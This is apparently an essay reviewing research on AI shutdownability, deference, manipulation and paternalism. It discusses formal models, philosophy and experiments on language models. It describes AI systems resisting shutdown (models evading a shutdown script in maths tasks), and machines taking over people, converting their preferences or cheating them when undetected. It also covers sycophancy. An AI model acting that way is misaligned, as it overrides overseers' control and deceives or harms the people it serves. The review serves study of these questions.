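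They tested the training method on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. An agent played the same grid 64 times in a row without being able to tell which round it was in, and its reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the round number, N is how many earlier rounds had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length. With λ set at 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long round four times running earns 0.81 times the normal reward for a fifth long round and about 1.23 times for a short one. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

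Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the delay button almost every time. They scored 0.20 for neutrality, on a scale where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often, while agents with the new reward scored 0.99. The new agents learned about as quickly as the ordinary ones and collected 90 per cent of the coins available in the length they had chosen, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary agents. In another grid, with one coin for each length, the new agents' neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

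Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. In grids they had not seen before, the networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality and were more useful than ordinary agents. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their language-model results, so they reran those experiments. The corrected paper reports that four language models chose to accept a loss to influence their shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training. In one question, accepting the loss would lower a legal summary's score by two points whenever shutdown came, but raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 by making a late shutdown more likely. The models' answers about imaginary shutdowns are weaker evidence than their behaviour in a real one would be.

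### Stopping when asked

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad replies to Thornley with the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem covers only the first sort of preference. An agent might resist shutdown when nobody has asked it to stop, because it prefers to carry on, yet prefer to stop once someone has asked.

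A request to stop could change the agent's preference in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly, as in the off-switch game. It also means that carrying on would defy someone, which an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may dislike in itself. Human irrationality can weaken only the first effect. If the cataloguing machine knows that the librarian has misread the budget, her request is weak evidence about whether it should stop, but ignoring her would still defy her.

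An agent with this dislike violates Thornley's condition that it not care in itself about interfering with the button. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike such interference, but doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough, partly because interference is a complicated concept. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He points out that his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a prediction, but a weaker one to the remedy, which Thornley and colleagues intend as a backup in case an agent turns out not to care about people's requests.

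Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off having kept the money. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, and a neutral agent likewise ignores its influence on when it stops. In Thornley and colleagues' main grid, the best coin is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown gets 3, while one that picks a length at random averages 2.5. Their measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each round only with the best possible round of the same length. In the library, a neutral machine would not spend even a minute asking for another week, though the librarian might gladly agree.

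### Putting the instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues argue in a December 2025 paper that a safe machine needs both uncertainty about what people want and room for incomplete preferences. Neither makes the machine obey a shutdown order that it is sure is wrong, so they propose that obeying shutdown orders should outrank any amount of task value.

Suppose a machine's utility is the sum of a value for its task and a value for obeying. If obeying is worth 100, the machine will disobey for a task worth 101, and increasing the value of obeying only raises that threshold. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the machine compare its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. They call these utilities non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the lower good can equal the higher one. The value of shutting down also has to depend on what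 the person says, since a machine that always valued it would switch itself off without being asked. They admit that this dependence is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

The machine would obey however foolish it thought the order, but a strict ranking causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If a week of testing its switch would raise the chance of a proper shutdown from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, the machine should spend the week testing, and then look for further tests. Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste resources checking it repeatedly. Designers could tell the machine to ignore differences in the chance of a proper shutdown above some threshold, but it would then trade a little safety for task value whenever that chance was above the threshold. They would also have to stop it from talking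 people out of ordering a shutdown.

### Authority over one's own life

These designs could make a machine comply, but they don't explain why people's mistaken decisions deserve respect. One reason is that people have authority over their own lives. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. An adult may refuse an operation because she dislikes hospitals, if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate her decision. A surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds as he predicted.

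Under this standard, irrationality matters only when it is severe enough to leave a person unable to make the decision, as the toddler is unable to decide whether to stop the car. When a person is able to decide, as the smoker is about smoking, a machine could be certain that it knew better and still have a reason not to interfere.

Consent also matters whether or not the person chooses well. It separates borrowing someone's car from stealing it, even if the journey is the same. A prediction of consent cannot fully replace it, because a machine that is 98 per cent sure that Alice would agree to a hotel still does not have her agreement. When Rob was confident enough to overrule her, his calculation counted only how much she would enjoy the hotel, not her right to choose it. But irrationality can make it hard to tell whether someone has consented. If a patient accepts surgery when told that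 90 per cent survive, but refuses when told that 10 per cent die, it is unclear which answer should count.

### Who is entitled to decide

Personal authority and individual consent don't settle decisions that affect many people, such as whether to switch off a machine that runs a power grid. Those decisions depend on legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to make them. A civil servant may carry out a policy he thinks foolish because voters elected the government that chose it. He can object or resign, but he may not secretly carry out a better policy.

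The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that the normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that they will better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying than by relying on their own judgement. A novice sailor should obey an experienced skipper for this reason. On this view, a machine much wiser than people would have little reason to obey them, and people might often have reason to obey the machine.

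Raz's account leaves room for some human authority. Even the best driver should keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses, and a wise machine could have reason to follow human rules that coordinate many people. Raz also thought that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. That view could prevent a machine from gaining authority over whom Alice marries, but it would not give Alice authority over the machine. People who think authority comes from a fair procedure would say it doesn't matter whether the machine is wiser, just as clever citizens don't get extra votes.

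These reasons can influence an agent only if it cares about them. A paperclip maximiser could understand consent perfectly and ignore it. Designers might therefore try to make an assistant respect people's authority, but still want something like neutrality in case they fail.

### When Claude is sure that it is right

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, including people's ability to retrain it or shut it down. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to take part in things it considers seriously wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction.

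The constitution also considers cases where Claude is confident that resisting would be good. It says Claude might be right, and that people might agree if they had the same evidence. But they don't have that evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust based on what they do know.

A simple example shows why deference could make sense. Suppose 100 machines are each sure that shutting them down would be a mistake. Ninety-five are right, and people would lose 1 unit of value by stopping each of them. Five are wrong, and each would do 100 units of harm if it carried on. If people can't tell the two groups apart, they lose 95 units if all the machines stop and 500 if all of them resist. Stopping is better even though the machines are right 95 per cent of the time, so the case for it doesn't require people to have better judgement. The argument applies only while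 people can't check which machines to trust, and Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

Each machine could accept this calculation and still believe it was one of the 95. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to give safety a priority that does not depend on Claude doubting its own judgement or on reasoning from its other values. The constitution accepts that Claude will then sometimes submit to correction when resisting would have been better.

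The constitution bases Anthropic's final say on current laws and norms, which make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, rather than on any claim that Anthropic is especially wise. This avoids Raz's problem, because a company can be responsible for a machine that reasons better than its staff. But legal responsibility for a product is a weaker claim to authority than the consent of the people the product affects, most of whom had no say in who would oversee Claude.

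## When human irrationality gives a reason to manipulate

According to the argument from human irrationality, a superintelligent system would manipulate people as well as disobey them. It would do so only if it had a reason to prefer manipulation to honest persuasion, trade or leaving people alone. That reason depends on whether its goal is to serve people.

### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya with reasons to change her plans. He could make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, nag her, make her doubt her judgement or threaten to end their friendship. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to find a definition that covers them all.

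Some say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. A looser definition requires only that the influence be hidden. This covers lies and framing effects but not Irving's nagging, which Tonya can hardly fail to notice. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

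Another view is that manipulation is trickery, which gives someone a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Iago's treatment of Othello fits this well, but nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick. They look more like pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient know he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that a manipulator gets people to make mistakes, whether they adopt a faulty attitude or give in against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and that influences only resemble typical manipulation more or less closely.

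Noggle's account is the most closely connected to irrationality, because giving in against one's better judgement is a standard example of it. A perfectly rational Tonya would be immune to that kind of pressure. But she would still believe a well-forged letter, so perfect rationality would protect her from only some kinds of manipulation.

It is also unclear whether a machine can manipulate people without intending to. The encyclopedia entry describes hypothetical software that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever makes users buy more or stay longer. It might settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's definition could cover such software, because he thinks manipulators disregard whether their influence reveals reasons to its target, and software that selects only for sales disregards this too.

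*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four things to look for in a machine: an incentive to change people, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. None is easy to measure. To judge harm, for example, we need to know how someone would have changed without the machine, and people often change for the better because of what they read. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. By that definition, Irving's nagging would count as coercion, which seems too strong.

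*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI manipulates someone by covertly steering them towards an objective that it hides from them. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to help him quit, and it secretly conditions him to find cigarettes disgusting. This definition might not apply because he knows the objective, although many people would feel manipulated. Under any definition, the argument from irrationality holds only if the machine gains more from bypassing or exploiting people's faulty reasoning than from helping them reason better.

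### Taking over in order to help

An assistant agent wants people to get what they want, but it might still have a reason to take control of them, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix. They model a person as a set of goals and a planner that turns those goals into actions. In their example, a machine can either leave a person alone or make her behave in the way that perfectly achieves some goal of the machine's choosing. The second option represents anything from propaganda to drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

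They call this overriding a person's goals. By their definition, a machine overrides her goals when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that she does much worse by her real goals than she could have. An advertisement does this if it tricks her into buying something useless, but not if it tells her about something useful.

Suppose the smoker, left alone, gets 70 units of what he wants because he keeps giving in to cravings. If the machine took over and made him pursue his own goals perfectly, he would get 100. A machine that maximises his reward therefore takes over. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such a machine always gains by taking over if the person is less than perfectly rational. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serves an irrational person best if it sometimes disobeys, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion "the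 darker side of that argument".

This result supports the argument from human irrationality better than any other formal result on assistant agents. The person's irrationality itself provides the motive, because the 30 units are exactly what his mistakes lose him. But the proof assumes that he does not mind being taken over. Armstrong and Mindermann add a variable to the model that records whether the machine has taken control, then give the person a reward function that ignores it. They admit in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". If the smoker values choosing for himself at more than 30 units, a machine that understands his goals will not take control.

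They also point out that their definition has no natural default, so a machine that fails to make someone perfectly rational has overridden that person's goals too. Leaving the smoker alone produces a regret of 30 and so counts as overriding his goals, while rewiring his brain produces a regret of 0 and does not. This is close to the opposite of what most people mean by overriding someone's goals, and it suggests that nobody can define manipulation by its results alone.

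A fixed value for self-determination has the same weakness as a fixed value for obeying shutdown orders, because a capable enough machine could expect gains that outweigh it. Designers who want firmer protection could forbid the machine to take over without consent, however large the expected gains.

Besides taking over or doing nothing, the AI could talk to the smoker, which is the most obvious way to help. Suppose honest advice and a few well-timed reminders would get him to 95. Taking over would then add only 5, so a modest preference for running his own life would rule it out. A superintelligent system would presumably be very good at giving advice, so its advantage over him strengthens the case for taking over only to the extent that his mistakes persist after a good explanation.

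The machine might also be wrong about what he wants. If taking over would get him 100 when it has understood his goals and 20 when it has not, and leaving him alone would get him 70, it should take over only if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that it has understood them.

Even perfectly rational people are not completely safe in this model. Suppose a rational woman gets 100 by herself, and the machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to one set of goals for her. It assigns the other 1 per cent to the strange possibility that, once it has taken over, she really wants whatever it makes her pursue. It could make her press a button all day, which is worth 60 by the likely goals and 5,000 by the strange ones. The average is 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 109.4, which is more than 100, so it takes over. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for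 a tiny probability. The motive comes from the machine's uncertainty about what counts as her goal, not from any flaw in her reasoning.

### Nudges and bans

Governments and employers also have to decide what to do about other people's mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, start with a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She could choose the order she thinks is best for the customers, choose at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Since she has to choose some order, Thaler and Sunstein think she should take the first option.

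They make the same case for automatic enrolment in pension plans. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Employees could still choose not to save, and employers have to set some default.

Steering is unavoidable, but that does not make every kind of steering acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is taking a packed underground train to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

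Thaler and Sunstein later added a safeguard. Their book *Nudge*, as quoted in a 2016 paper also called *Libertarian Paternalism*, defines a nudge as something that forbids nothing, barely changes anyone's economic incentives, and is "easy and cheap to avoid". A customer who wants cake can walk past the fruit. But a superintelligent system might know exactly which words would make her choose fruit today. It could leave every option open and still determine what she took, so its influence would look like a nudge without being easy to avoid.

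In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues that nudges do not go far enough. She says that people value freedom of choice because they believe they are good at choosing, and that psychologists have shown they often are not. She would pull antifreeze away from the mouth of someone who mistook it for a sports drink and refused to believe her warning. She thinks many everyday choices are essentially the same, and would ban cigarettes. For her, whether to interfere depends only on whether it would do more good than harm. A review, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes this as paternalism about means only, because the government would help people achieve goals they had set themselves.

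Conly comes close to the argument from human irrationality, with a government in place of the machine, but she does not conclude that anyone should manipulate people. She objects that nudges manipulate people, which fails to respect their reasoning, and still let them ruin their health, a combination she calls "the worst of both worlds". A ban is at least public, so people can argue against it and vote out the politicians who passed it.

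Conly also denies that irrationality gives any group a claim to rule, because everyone shares the same weaknesses. That argument would not apply to a machine without those weaknesses, so someone who accepts her cost-benefit test needs another reason to reject rule by a superintelligent system. Her insistence on democratic government may be one, because nobody has elected the machine.

### What the planner would have to know

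John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good. But in *On Liberty* (1859), he allows anyone to seize someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time for a warning, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, only the person crossing can judge whether it is worth the risk, so others should give a warning and let the person cross, unless the person is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect.

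Drinking antifreeze is like crossing the bridge that is sure to collapse. Smoking is more like crossing the risky one, since many smokers know the danger and some think the pleasure is worth it. Mill's exception for emergencies would also apply less often to a machine that could explain a danger to millions of people at once.

Mill also held that each person is the best judge of their own good, as Law & Liberty's *Fat, Stupid and in Debt* recounts. Conly's evidence counts against this as a general claim. But planners may not know any better, a weaker point that the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend in detail in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019). They list what planners would need to know but usually don't: people's true preferences, how strong each bias is, what people already do to control it, how biases interact, and how all this varies from person to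 person.

A well-meant correction can do harm simply because biases interact. Suppose a smoker cares too little about the future but also exaggerates his risk of cancer. The second mistake partly cancels the first. A planner who noticed only the exaggeration and corrected it would make him smoke more.

Sunstein answers, in the Cato Institute's *Hayekian Behavioral Economics Oxymoron*, that planners can find out what people choose when they are well informed and free enough from bias. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, reply that planners learn this about particular kinds of people in particular circumstances, and cannot generalise the findings to a varied population. Sunstein concedes that planners may see biases where there are none, and may have biases and bad incentives of their own.

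A superintelligent assistant that spoke to the smoker every day might have most of the knowledge that human planners lack. *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010) accepts that policymakers with all the relevant information could make people better off by their own standards. The objection that planners know too little therefore weakens as the machine learns more, except about people's true preferences, which observation alone cannot establish. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the smoker, even if he gets it wrong, could still object however much the machine knew.

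### Preferences that a machine can change

So far the person's goals have stayed the same while the machine helped, nudged or overruled him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that can change the preferences they are meant to satisfy. In one of its examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100.

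If the machine scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him breaks even after two steps and is worth 800 after ten, so the machine converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than the machine could make them without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Designers could make the machine plan less far ahead, but this can create other bad incentives. For example, a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, because it doesn't account for users later losing trust in it.

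The designers could choose a different version of Bob to judge the machine, but each choice causes its own trouble:

| Whose preferences count | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, because he will enjoy the theories later |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he dislikes the theories, but if he starts out liking them and later loses interest, draws him back in |
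| Every version of Bob that could exist | Does nothing, because no other plan suits them all |

A machine that follows someone's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. A machine that follows his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him writing, even though he loses 10 units at every step, as measured by his new preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the machine and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the machine too cautious to be much use.

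All of this can happen even if Bob is rational. The model contains only his changing scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the scores could describe a girl who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the others. The machine has an incentive to influence people because they can change and its training rewards it for their satisfaction. An assistant trained this way may make people easier to please even if it has no opinion about how well they reason.

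Irrationality matters because it gives the machine more ways to bring about the change. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues observe that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so. They suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want (for example, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month) and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking beforehand would protect Bob from conversion, because he would refuse, but the girl would refuse too and miss out on the piano.

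### What an independent agent gains from people's mistakes

An independent agent manipulates people only if they have something it wants or could get in its way. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a paperclip-making machine that needs zinc owned by people. Suppose the zinc is worth 100 units to the machine and would cost 40 to buy. Tricking the owners would cost 60 if they are careful and 10 if they are gullible. The machine would therefore buy from careful owners and trick gullible ones. If it had no use for zinc, it would do neither, however gullible the owners were.

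The machine could influence even perfectly rational owners. The economist Emir Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to change what people do, all of which work on people who reason perfectly: giving them incentives, making an action easier and giving them information.

The third works surprisingly well, even when the person knows what the persuader is doing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

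The prosecutor's best investigation always gives the result "guilty" for guilty defendants, and gives it for innocent ones with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees this result, she correctly calculates that the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Conviction is then as good as acquittal by her standards, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie. The prosecutor could give her a positive reason to convict by making the investigation very slightly more accurate.

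Comparing this with other investigations shows how little the judge gains from hearing him:

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Fully accurate | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best, with a rational judge | 60 | 70 |
| A test that always says "guilty", with a judge who believes it | 100 | 30 |

The rational judge is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence. The prosecutor has chosen evidence just strong enough to change her decision, so all the benefit goes to him. He has not lied, hidden his purpose or exploited any mistake in her reasoning, so on most definitions he has not manipulated her, even though half the people she convicts are innocent.

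The last row adds a gullible judge who takes every result at face value. Her irrationality gets the prosecutor another 40 convictions, but he could get the first 60 with a rational judge. The rational judge is protected only if she knows how he designed the test. If he secretly rigged it, she might reason perfectly from the result and still be badly misled.

A bias can also make someone harder to persuade. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a correct verdict. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to her, acquitting a guilty defendant 0 and convicting an innocent one −2. She then convicts only if she is at least 75 per cent sure of guilt, so the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3/0.75, or 40 per cent, of cases. An independent agent would want to know exactly which mistakes people make, because a mistake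 could either help or obstruct it.

### When honesty or trade would serve it better

If the judge convicted only when she was certain, the prosecutor could do no better than a completely accurate investigation, which would give him 30 convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader should reveal everything when its payoff is a convex function of the listener's beliefs. Roughly, this means it gains more from making her views more extreme than it loses by sometimes moving them the wrong way. When the function is concave, it should reveal nothing. An agent that did not value truth would therefore still be honest with people who demanded conclusive evidence, provided it could not fake that evidence.

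A superintelligent AI would also benefit from being honest when it depends on people making good decisions. If the paperclip machine needs miners to find zinc, misleading them about geology would leave it with less zinc. Its interests can overlap with theirs in one matter and conflict in another, so it might teach the miners geology while deceiving them about what it plans to do with the metal.

Thompson asks when such a machine would trade for the zinc rather than steal it. It trades if people are able and willing to punish theft severely enough. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a machine that takes less from them. Even a machine with no rivals has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, because over the years it can take more from productive people than from ruined ones. If people have nothing worth stealing yet, they can refuse to produce more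 than they need to survive unless the machine pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the machine and it cares only about the short term.

The same reasoning applies to tricks, except that people may not notice them. Suppose honest trade is worth 10 units a month to the machine, a month of cheating is worth 50, and people never deal with the machine again once they catch it cheating. If it values each month at 90 per cent of the one before, honest trade is worth 100 units altogether. Cheating every month is worth more if the chance of being caught each month is below about 44 per cent. People's errors matter a great deal here, because gullible victims may go on trading long after careful ones would have stopped. Good records and outside inspectors could make up for some of that gullibility without making anyone more rational.

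Irrationality might even protect people from theft. In Thompson's model, people punish the machine only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting the theft go. A machine that knew this could steal small amounts without being punished. Someone angry enough to punish it at a loss would deter it more, as long as it knew about their temper in advance.

All these reasons to trade depend on people having something that the machine cannot get more easily by itself. Thompson's optimism would not apply to a machine with its own mines, factories and power stations, strong enough to ignore any punishment. Such a machine would have little reason to trade with people or to manipulate them. If it wanted their zinc, it could take it, however well or badly the owners reasoned.

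## What experiments with current AI systems show

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent AI, but researchers can test parts of the argument on language models, the systems behind chatbots. If these models already treated people as too irrational to heed, that would be some evidence that better reasoning leads an AI to dismiss human judgment. The evidence would be limited, because developers train the models on human writing and then usually reward them for answers that people rate highly. A more capable AI built another way might behave differently.

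### How rational models expect people to be

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems that people had already answered. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it gave answers closer to the human ones.

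Rationality doesn't require choosing the option with the highest average payout. Someone who dislikes risk can choose a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 without breaking any axiom of rational choice. So some of what the models missed was ordinary caution, which is not an error.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing a sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both rankings were close to the one expected if the chooser is noisily rational. People, like the models, overestimate how rational others are. An assistant that overestimated the smoker's rationality would treat his purchases as good evidence that he would rather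 smoke than quit.

Some later models predict human errors better, at least when they have more information. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people complete classic decision tasks while chatting with a bot. Some of them first had to keep track of a confusing series of facts about imaginary musicians. The participants showed framing effects and a bias towards the status quo, and in some of the tasks the extra mental effort made these stronger. Models that had each person's demographic details and the earlier conversation reproduced these patterns. Models from the GPT-4 family did this better than the newer GPT-5.

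*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, from July 2026, reports a similar dependence on context. The study compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics and then updated their opinions. When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six predicted the final one without a systematic lean. When they had to infer the starting opinion from a profile of the person, all six failed. The models also predicted that people would change their minds more often, but by smaller amounts, than they did, and could not predict which comments people would find convincing.

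A superintelligent system would presumably predict people's choices better than GPT-4o did, because bad predictions would spoil almost any plan that involved people. But premise 2 of the argument, that such a system will know people are irrational, requires more than having read the psychology. GPT-4o predicted choices as if people were calculating averages, even though its training data almost certainly described loss aversion many times.

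Games measure more directly how much reasoning a model expects from people. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all reason this far and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which is what players would choose if they were all perfectly rational and all knew it.

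Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play this game 50 times each against imaginary humans, other AI models and "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them guessed lower against AI than against humans. The typical guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves first, other AIs second and humans last. The evidence for the gap between humans and AIs is strong, but the evidence that models place themselves above other AIs is much weaker, because the difference in guesses there averaged only about one point.

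A guess of 20 against humans is also quite accurate, since two groups of students in earlier experiments averaged about 37 and 29, so guesses of about 24 and 20 would have won. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models take the place of a participant in these and other experiments. The models mostly guessed lower than people had, and the paper concluded that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But the models did not consistently overestimate the students. All five guessed below the winning number against the first group, one by more than 20 points, but four of the five guessed above it against the second. The instructions complicate the result, because they told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents.

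The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed about 8 on average against people who had scored well on a test of reflective thinking, and about 28 against people who had scored badly. Human irrationality affected the model's choice as it would any competent player's, because it changes which number wins. The game didn't require the model to hold its opponents in contempt, and it didn't test whether the model would ignore their wishes.

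### Flattery, taste and shutdown

Current models tend to agree with people too much, a fault that researchers call sycophancy, whereas models that thought human judgement was worthless might be expected to contradict people often. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, in which each model responded to people who were already leaning towards one side of a decision. Every model gave more considerations for the person's leaning than against it, and on average every model flattered people and appeared to agree with them. The models became neither more nor less sycophantic over time. Counting considerations is an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because if people usually lean towards the better option, an honest adviser would also find more to say for it, though the flattery is harder to explain in that way.

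A model can be sycophantic without trusting the user's judgment, even though sycophancy looks like the opposite of distrust. If a model agreed with people because it thought they were usually right, telling it to put accuracy first should change little. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with this instruction, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and sycophancy fell in all eight. So at least some of the agreement did not come from a belief that the user was right.

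Without the instruction, Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was cold towards users in 26.4 per cent of the conversations designed to test for this, and the other seven models were cold in at most 5.5 per cent. With the instruction, coldness rose significantly in seven of the eight models across the full set of 500 conversations. *FIGS* calls this drawback a "paternalism trap". The label is apt because a model that has learned only to please or correct people has no good way to decide when a person's own view should prevail.

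Developers may also deliberately train models to discount human judgement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a training method that identifies human ratings likely to be biased and corrects for them, so that models learn something closer to what people would say after careful thought. The method assumes that people have true preferences which bias can hide. That may be reasonable for someone rating answers in a hurry, but it is a normative assumption that the designers make for the model.

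Models also undervalue people's work in a way unrelated to psychology. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The final version of the study covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and used five models as both writers and judges. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

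This could mean that each model recognises and favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After adjusting for how much the judges as a whole liked each writer's text, and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. The models seem to prefer the same kind of prose, whichever of them wrote it. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two descriptions often mattered more than their content. In the runs that recorded order, it typically decided about 40 per cent of items, and one model chose the second text about nine times in ten.

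Preferring a style of description is very different from dismissing someone's judgement. But a more capable machine that overrated work written in its own style could overrule people because of that bias, even if it had no settled view about human irrationality. Its confidence would then be unjustified in exactly the way Neth worried about. Better reasoning might remove the bias, but a machine that judges its work by its own taste would have trouble noticing it.

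Shutdown tests measure whether models obey when obeying interrupts their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found a way to keep answering problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's figure also fell to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem.

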